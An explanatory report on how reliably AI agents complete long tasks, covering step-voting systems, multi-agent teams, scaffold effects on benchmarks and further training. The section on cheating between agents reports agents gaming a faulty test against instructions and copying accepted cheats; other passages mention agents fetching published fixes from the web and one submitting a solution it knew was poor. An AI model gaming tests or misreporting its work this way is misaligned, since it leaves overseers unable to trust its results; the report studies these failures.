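Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data fitted well with a version of the p^t formula in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less.

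Ord has since revised this view, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the chance of failure per minute probably falls during a task. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

This can be consistent with the running-sum experiment, in which models became less accurate over time. METR's tasks differ from one another much more than turns of addition do, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce Ord's pattern by itself. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 25% of two-hour tasks, but it completes 41% because it still does well on the easy half. Agents that can test their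 work also have time to recover from mistakes on a long task.

The data do not establish that failures on long tasks come from a chain of steps. A long task might instead be hard because it contains one very difficult part. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess, and finds that this fits the data about as well as a chain-of-steps model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that no theory can yet predict how performance declines with length. It adds that systems increasingly depend on their scaffolds to recover from errors, which makes it hard to isolate the model's own reliability.

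### Correcting errors one step at a time

The p^t formula also assumes that nothing corrects a mistake. If an agent uses tests to catch and fix nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. A failed test helped the accounting firm's agent in this way by exposing the second bug in the sales report.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took error correction much further. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

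The MAKER system makes a separate series of calls for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The call does not include the rest of the history, so old mistakes there cannot influence the answer. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then uses the position from that answer as the input for the next move.

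How reliable is such a vote? Suppose that each call returns the right answer with probability p and otherwise always returns the same wrong answer. With k = 3, the right answer might win by five votes to two. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by five to two. The first sequence has probability p^5 × (1−p)^2 and the second p^2 × (1−p)^5, so the first is (p/(1−p))^3 times as likely. The same ratio holds for every possible sequence, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. For any k, the right answer therefore wins with probability:

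```
1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)
```

At a step accuracy of 99%, (1−p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely. Over the whole 20-disk puzzle, this has a dramatic effect:

| Required lead, k | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Less than 1 in 10^4576 | 1 |
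| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Less than 1 in 10^46 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

A lead of five votes would be enough for a task of about 100 million steps. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

Voting works only on small steps. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 1,000 moves without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. A vote on complete solutions would therefore need tens of thousands of attempts before two correct ones were likely to agree.

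For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model that doesn't reason at length. In preliminary tests, some models with more advanced reasoning had similar error rates on single moves but would have cost far more. The researchers set k at 3, which was enough because the model made fewer mistakes than in the worked example. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

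MAKER also discarded any answer in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Normal answers were wrong roughly once in a thousand, but those of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten. The researchers had first used a program to repair badly formatted answers, but they found that discarding them was safer because a formatting mistake was often a sign of confused reasoning.

Discarding them also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Both votes were wrong more often than expected by chance, which shows that some moves were harder than others. One move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

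### When the wrong answer wins the vote

Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, the right one wins about 23% of the time when voting continues until one answer leads by three votes. With a required lead of ten, it wins less than 2% of the time. But a right answer with a probability of 40% would usually win without a majority if the other 60% were split evenly among six different wrong answers.

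In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle in which the wrong answer wins the vote. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row and must swap places by sliding and jumping. With n pieces of each colour, the solution takes (n+1)^2 − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé provided the full strategy, split the work into single moves and required a lead of three votes, much as MAKER does.

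With 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 failed every time, although the solution has only 255 moves. With 16, it succeeded 96% of the time, so length alone cannot explain the failures. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. It tended to add an extra piece to a long row of identical blue ones. Because it kept making the same mistake, voting selected the wrong answer, and no later call could undo it.

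One remedy was to give the model slightly more context. When the votes on a move disagree, the system has the model predict the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before, then counts what each prediction implies for the disputed move. On the hardest move with 15 pieces, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. The new method raised success on that puzzle from 0% to 100%, but used more than five times as many tokens.

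The difficult moves also differed from model to model. A vote among several models might therefore correct mistakes that a vote among one model's answers would confirm, provided that the models don't share weaknesses.

The Tower of Hanoi suits step-by-step voting unusually well. Its errors are rare and fairly evenly spread, and each disk has its own number, so a model is less likely to lose count. A short description of the position contains everything needed for the next move. The researchers also supplied a strategy that determines each move exactly, so correct answers match word for word and a simple program can count the votes.

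The accounting firm's bug report has few of these advantages. Nobody could list the eight steps in advance, because the sales report became relevant only after a test failed. Two engineers might write equally good fixes that share almost no code, so a program that looks for exact matches would count the fixes as disagreeing. An early decision, such as which time zone to use, could also affect every later step.

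Meyerson and colleagues do not settle how to divide such tasks. In a preliminary test on multiplying large numbers, they had the model propose ways to split each problem and vote on the proposals, with promising results. They acknowledge that some important problems may be impossible to divide into small steps, or that a way to divide them may be impractical to find.

### One agent or several

Many commercial systems divide work among agents with broader roles, such as researcher, programmer and reviewer. The agents exchange messages, and each may carry out dozens of steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares such teams with single agents. Its April 2026 version covers 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

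The researchers kept the tools, prompts and computing budgets as equal as they could. They tested four team designs. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate among themselves. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct messages between agents.

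| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
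| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best result in finance was a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each action depends on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object in three turns. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting needed doing separately. The extra messages used up budget the agents needed for the work itself.

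Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams tend not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain. Their results mostly fit this rule, but WorkBench is a partial exception, and six benchmarks are not many for setting a threshold. On two of the benchmarks, they ran only 20 tasks per combination. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

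Kim and colleagues estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while centralised teams amplified them 4.4 times. These estimates, based on the text that the agents produced, measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. Teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the failure rate of single agents. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents.

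The statistical evidence for error amplification as a cause is also weak. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts success from features of the model, task and team. It explained about 37% of the variation in success on combinations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). The term for error amplification was not statistically significant (p = 0.658), but an effect would have been hard to detect because the researchers used one amplification figure for each team design on all six benchmarks. The formula was better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the combinations left out.

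Independent teams did poorly while MAKER succeeded with independent calls, but the two systems handled outputs differently. MAKER compares the answers and keeps one that clearly leads, whereas the teams' outputs went into the final answer uncompared, mistakes included. A coordinator can catch some of these mistakes. Agents in centralised teams overlooked something they had already established at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But more communication also introduces mistakes. Misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones.

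### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that see one another's work can also pick up bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

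Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' programs and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout, so a developer who tested only single agents would have seen little sign of the problem.

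Cheating also began without an example to copy. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. When agents in teams with an empty file didn't receive it, 4 out of 68 cheated.

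Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved one of 172 cheating programs. Of the 172 agents that then saw these programs, 59 cheated too, although nearly all the programs were labeled "rejected". Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and Vaid found that changing only the label had a large effect. But even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a test that no honest program could pass.

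Vaid tested how far one agent's cheating could spread by building networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheating agents reached only 12%.

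Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 82% of warned agents still cheated when the cheat in the file was labeled "accepted", compared with 20% when it had no label.

Voting depends on agents making mistakes independently, which they no longer do when they copy one another. If ten agents have all seen the same cheat accepted, their agreement is little better evidence than one agent's answer. MAKER avoids this problem because no call's input includes another call's vote.

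The behaviour varied between models and settings. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The cheating also did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

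Every problem in these experiments had a test that only a cheat could pass, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. A company therefore can't use the rates to predict how often its own agents will cheat. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the shared file would stop them spreading.

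## How much of an agent's performance comes from its scaffold

Researchers measure a scaffold's effect by running the same model in different scaffolds on the same tasks. Some have found differences of nearly 30 percentage points, while others have found almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from their choice of scaffolds and tasks. Many of the smaller differences are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same system.

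### Choosing a baseline

A score on an agent benchmark depends on the model, the scaffold, the tasks and the budget. Measuring the scaffold's contribution requires choosing a baseline. Suppose the accounting firm's agent fixes 60 out of 100 old bugs. A model with no scaffold can't open the program's files, so compared with that baseline, the scaffold accounts for all 60 fixes. But if the same model fixes 57 of the bugs when run with Mini-SWE-Agent, the scaffold of about 100 lines, then the firm's more elaborate scaffold adds only three fixes to what the simpler one achieves.

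The environment an agent runs in also affects its score. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded some early runs on SWE-bench Verified because the agents had web access. In 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent had fetched the published fix from GitHub.

The effect of a scaffold can also differ from one model to another. The scores in this table are invented:

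| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Model B | 60% | 66% | 63% |
| Average | 50% | 68% | 59% |

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes. Here, switching to the elaborate scaffold adds 18 points on average, and switching from Model A to Model B adds 8. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the other. The elaborate scaffold adds 30 points for Model A but only 6 for Model B, so the average of 18 describes neither model well. The interaction also reverses the ranking, with Model B leading by 20 points in the simple scaffold but trailing by 4 in the elaborate one.

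The spread of the four scores, measured by their squared distances from the overall average, splits into the same parts. The scaffold accounts for 61%, the model for 12% and the interaction for 27%. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares scaffolds on medical tasks, adds the interaction to the scaffold's effect and calls the sum the "harness share", which would be 88% in the invented table. But the interaction involves the model just as much, and adding it to the model's effect instead would give the model a share of 39%.

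These percentages also depend on which models are in the table. If Model A were much weaker and scored 5% and 10%, the choice of model would account for 99% of the spread and the scaffold for about 1%, even though the elaborate scaffold would still add 6 points for Model B.

The scaffold can matter more than the model when the models are nearly equal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with similar coding scores in three scaffolds, from a minimal one to one that checked each step and could undo mistakes. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. A high ratio was likely because the models were so similar, and the researchers limit their argument to models of comparable ability. In six of nine comparisons, changing the scaffold also reversed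 which of two models scored higher. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

An early attempt to put such gains on a common scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Ten points on a mathematics benchmark and ten points on a coding benchmark are hard to compare. The researchers therefore asked how much more computing power, or compute, a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and defined it in four steps:

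1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the enhancement, such as a scaffold, and measure the new performance.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the enhancement improves performance on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would. The improvement may not extend to other tasks, whereas extra training usually helps with many.

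Davidson and colleagues used published results for scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning rather than running their own experiments, and they could often calculate only a minimum for the gain. If a small model with an enhancement beats a large model without it, the gain must be greater than the ratio between the two models' training compute.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that has a model write several candidate programs, tests them, and explores further from the more promising ones. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 prompted with a few worked examples. Outside estimates suggested that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so LATS helped GPT-3.5 as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would have. But LATS could try five candidates at each of eight levels and call the model twice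 for each, so an answer could take about 80 times as much compute as a single call.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Individual estimates could be very uncertain. For LATS on a question-answering benchmark, the researchers had no suitable pair of models and had to extrapolate. The tenfold increase in compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had raised the score by 15 points, while LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent. If each further tenfold increase also added 15 points, matching LATS would take:

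```
10^(39/15) ≈ 400 times the compute
```

This calculation draws a line through only two data points. The measure also gives huge values for modest enhancements on benchmarks where extra training compute barely helps. It is undefined when a bare model can't do the task at all. No amount of extra training would let a bare model open the accounting firm's files, so C′ does not exist. Most agent benchmarks now consist of tasks like this, and recent studies usually compare one scaffold with another.

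### Evidence for large effects

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of agents on benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific work and other tasks. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models. Most benchmarks had both a specialist scaffold built for that benchmark and a general-purpose one, in which the model acts by writing Python code. In the strongest cases, the specialist scaffold achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate elsewhere that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving was equivalent to two years of progress.

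They also compared how much of the variation in accuracy scaffolds and models explain, measuring accuracy on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Price and benchmark together accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold to their formula explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model did.

Gundlach and colleagues stress that their results depend on the general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline. Many of the specialist scaffolds would have looked much better compared with a scaffold that had no tools. Developers may also have fitted the specialist scaffolds so closely to their benchmarks that these scaffolds would do worse elsewhere.

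Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so an easy benchmark can make its scaffold look good. The researchers reduced this problem by accounting for the benchmark first. The comparison probably still favours scaffolds, because the formula has to describe each model with a single number across all benchmarks, whereas a scaffold tested on one benchmark needs to fit only that benchmark's results.

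Some of the largest gaps on the leaderboard may come from a poor baseline. Zhang and colleagues cite the leaderboard's results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5 scored 46% in the specialist SWE-agent scaffold and 12% in the general-purpose one. The gap for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was almost 48 points. The general-purpose scaffold's low scores suggest that it was badly suited to fixing bugs.

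Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled test and registered the predictions in advance. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each:

- a simple loop, which alternates between reasoning and using tools
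- a planner, an actor that carries out the plan, and a rater that reviews progress
- a written plan, followed by a fresh prompt to carry it out

The largest gap was 28 points, on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. When Starace counted those attempts as wrong, the gap was 14 points.

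The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from the tools rather than from planning or review. The other two scaffolds, which had identical tools, raised Opus's results by similar amounts. But with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the scaffold with a separate plan did clearly worse than both others on the easier questions.

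### Evidence for small effects

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their coding scaffolds than a researcher puts into a simple loop. In February 2026, METR tested whether this extra work lets a model complete longer tasks half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a simple loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's own scaffold, Triframe. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and uses further calls to the model to rate them.

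METR used bootstrapping to estimate how much the results depended on chance, repeatedly resampling them at random and redoing the comparison each time. Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which is weak evidence that Codex was worse, but the difference is not statistically significant.

When METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the preliminary result barely changed. A more likely reason for the agents' results is that people normally check on these agents as they work, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

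METR's connection to the two commercial scaffolds was somewhat rough, and a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might have done better there. The simple scaffold they were compared with was also a good one. It already let the model use tools and see the results, so the finding covers only the effect of the extra engineering.

Another comparison found small differences in success but very large ones in token use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks:

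| Scaffold | Success, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Success, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For a given model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points. There were only 50 tasks, so each was worth 2 points, and nearly all of these differences could be due to chance. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although it took only slightly more turns.

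The true difference in cost may be smaller. Goose's total averages fewer than 800 tokens per turn, which is surprisingly low if every turn includes the instructions and the history so far. Goose may count tokens differently, and Vats and Golev also raise this possibility. Providers also often charge much less for input they have recently processed, so using 40 times as many tokens need not cost 40 times as much.

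The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. Goose often stopped when it could not solve a task, while OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. OpenCode more often ran out of time. If two agents have the same success rate, a firm may prefer the one that stops when it can't solve a task over the one that submits faulty fixes.

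### Comparing a new scaffold with a second run

An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even with nothing changed. Liu and Han measured how much of the apparent effect of scaffolds comes from this variation. They ran seven models in Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, and repeated some runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching to another scaffold also changed 13%, and switching to another model changed 26%.

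A single run can therefore be misleading, even on a large benchmark. On 445 other tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode was 3.4 points ahead of Mini-SWE-Agent, a lead that would have passed a standard significance test. When the two runs were combined, no difference between scaffolds was significant.

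Liu and Han calculated that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. A test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Many published gains from scaffolds are smaller than 13 points, and some are smaller than about 5.

None of the three scaffolds was consistently best, but some effects were too large to dismiss. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the 445 tasks. One likely cause is that OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when the length limit cut off an answer. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led Mini-SWE-Agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

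The cost difference between scaffolds also varied by model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest on the hardest tasks, while with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for Mini-SWE-Agent. But with one DeepSeek model, Mini-SWE-Agent took so many more steps that it used the most tokens overall.

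### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

If a good model plans and recovers from mistakes without help, an elaborate scaffold should add less to it. Results on bug fixing mostly support this. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o's published scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though they cover two models.

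*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, which has many more components. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, its lead was very small for the weakest, larger for the middle ones, and almost gone for the strongest (34.3% to 33.7%). A very weak model may be unable to use the extra components, while a strong one can often manage without them. However, the gap for the strongest Qwen model is only eight tasks, which could easily be chance.

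The pattern was different on open-ended work. Another benchmark, ProgramBench, lets an agent run and examine an existing program, then requires it to write a whole program that behaves the same way. Only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode on this benchmark. On GitTaskBench, which sets varied tasks involving existing code, OpenCode also helped only fairly strong models.

Hu and colleagues suggest that bug fixing follows a familiar routine and usually involves changing a few files, and that companies may have trained their models specifically for it. Open-ended work leaves more for the scaffold to organise, but the model has to be good enough to use the scaffold.

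To find out which components matter, they added five kinds to Mini-SWE-Agent and ran two strong models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The starting scores were 42.9 for Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives some of the changes in points:

| Change to Mini-SWE-Agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
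| Add subagents designed for this benchmark | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Shorten the history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| Add all five kinds of component | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| Use Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

Shortening the history more than halved the number of prompt tokens, but probably removed details that the agent needed later. Subagents with general roles, such as designing the architecture or writing tests, also lowered the scores. The useful subagents examined how the original program behaved, compared the new program with the original and reviewed the result.

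These components helped partly by correcting how much the agent explored. In one task, the agent ran the original program 133 times in Mini-SWE-Agent and passed only 25% of the tests. With all the components, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, the components increased the number of runs from three to 45 and the share of tests passed from 62% to 75%.

Starace had also predicted that stronger models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds. The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold, leaving out the attempts affected by the software fault:

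| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The first three rows list the Claude models from weakest to strongest. Among them, the prediction that the scaffold's effect would shrink with ability held for the easier questions but failed for the harder ones, where Opus had the largest gap of all. GPT-5.5, another leading model, had small gaps on both sets. Starace's overall statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differed between models but rejected the prediction.

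Results on Starace's harder questions and Hu and colleagues' open-ended tasks suggest that scaffolds can still matter for strong models on difficult work. But the two studies used few scaffolds and turned off the models' extended reasoning, so newer reasoning models may behave differently. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes the relationship between scaffold effects and model size as contested.

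Scores on bug-fixing benchmarks can also differ little between scaffolds because strong models already solve nearly every task. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-bench Pro, many of which could reject correct solutions. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the tasks in the revised version. Another scaffold could raise that score by at most 0.6 points, even if it might help more on harder tasks.

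### When the ranking of models changes

The same interactions can change which model appears to be best. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds, and also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, the two models solved the following numbers:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
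| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| The developer's own scaffold | 31 | 35 |

Claude leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points (five tasks) in OpenHands and trails it by 30 points (19 tasks) in PI. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could be chance, but chance is much less likely to explain GPT-6 Astra's lead in PI.

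Models did not always score highest in their own developer's scaffold. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of the study's three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra did not score highest in Codex on any of them. Spending more did not always improve results. On the command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% in PI at $4.66 per task, but only 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task.

Records of individual runs suggest why a scaffold can suit one model and not another. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that never finishes can block the agent until the whole task times out. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands in PI. In an image-editing task, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, started a program without telling it to close. The run in PI stalled until the 40-minute deadline, whereas in openJiuwen a similar command timed out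 after five minutes, and the agent found the mistake and completed the task.

OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs in the study for this reason, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept leaving out a required part of an edit command. A scaffold with clearer error messages or a simpler tool might have rescued some of these runs.

### Testing for typical performance and for the maximum

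A firm that wants to know how an agent will perform in practice should test it with the scaffold it plans to use. Gundlach and colleagues recommend this for leaderboards that aim to show typical performance. The tasks, tools, permissions and spending limits should also match normal use. If staff will answer the agent's questions, someone should do so in the test, since an agent designed for conversation may do worse alone. The firm needs enough tasks and repeated runs to tell a real difference from chance. It should record the cost and kinds of failure as well as the success rate.

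A test in one scaffold cannot show which model is better in general. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing every combination of at least two models and two scaffolds, as in the invented table at the start of this section, while keeping the tasks and limits the same. Liu and Han advise adding a second, unchanged run, which shows whether any difference is larger than normal variation.

Estimating the most a model can achieve takes more effort. Developers need this estimate when checking whether a model could do something dangerous, because someone else may later build a better scaffold for it. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result. Testers should also adapt the scaffolds to the model, supply useful tools, and raise the budget until doing so stops improving the results. Starace cites earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench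 Verified with limited effort of this kind and 62.2% with more.

The best of several scaffolds' scores tends to overstate performance, because it is often partly due to luck. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good and random variation gives each score a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the five scores will then be about 3.5 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this by using one set of tasks to choose the scaffold and another to measure its performance.

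Even a careful test gives only a lower limit on a model's ability, since nobody can test scaffolds that do not exist yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures before a model's measured ability reaches the level they consider dangerous.

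## Custom models made by further training

A firm that wants a better agent can improve the scaffold, or it can make a custom model by training a base model further. The further training can take anything from a few hours on a single chip to more computing power than was used to train the base model.

### When a prompt is enough

A prompt takes little effort to write and is easy to correct, so most developers try one before training a model further. A prompt is usually enough when the model only lacks information, such as which time zone an accounting firm's servers use. Facts that change are better kept in a file, where someone can edit them, than trained into the model's weights.

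Long prompts are also cheaper than they look. Suppose the firm's coding rules take up 3,000 tokens and its agent makes 1,000 calls a day. At $0.50 per million input tokens, sending the rules every time costs $1.50 a day. Training a model to follow the rules without having them in the prompt would take years to pay for itself through that saving alone.

Further training makes more sense when good work is easier to demonstrate or score than to describe. It can also let a small, cheap model do a job that would otherwise need a large one.

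### Five ways to train a base model further

| Method | What the developer needs | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | Hundreds to many thousands of good answers | Style, format and familiar routines |
| Add-on weights (LoRA) | The same examples, but much less memory | The same things, within a smaller range |
| Continued pretraining | Billions of tokens of raw text or code | Knowledge of a field |
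| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, a place to attempt them and a way to score the attempts | How the model works through a task |
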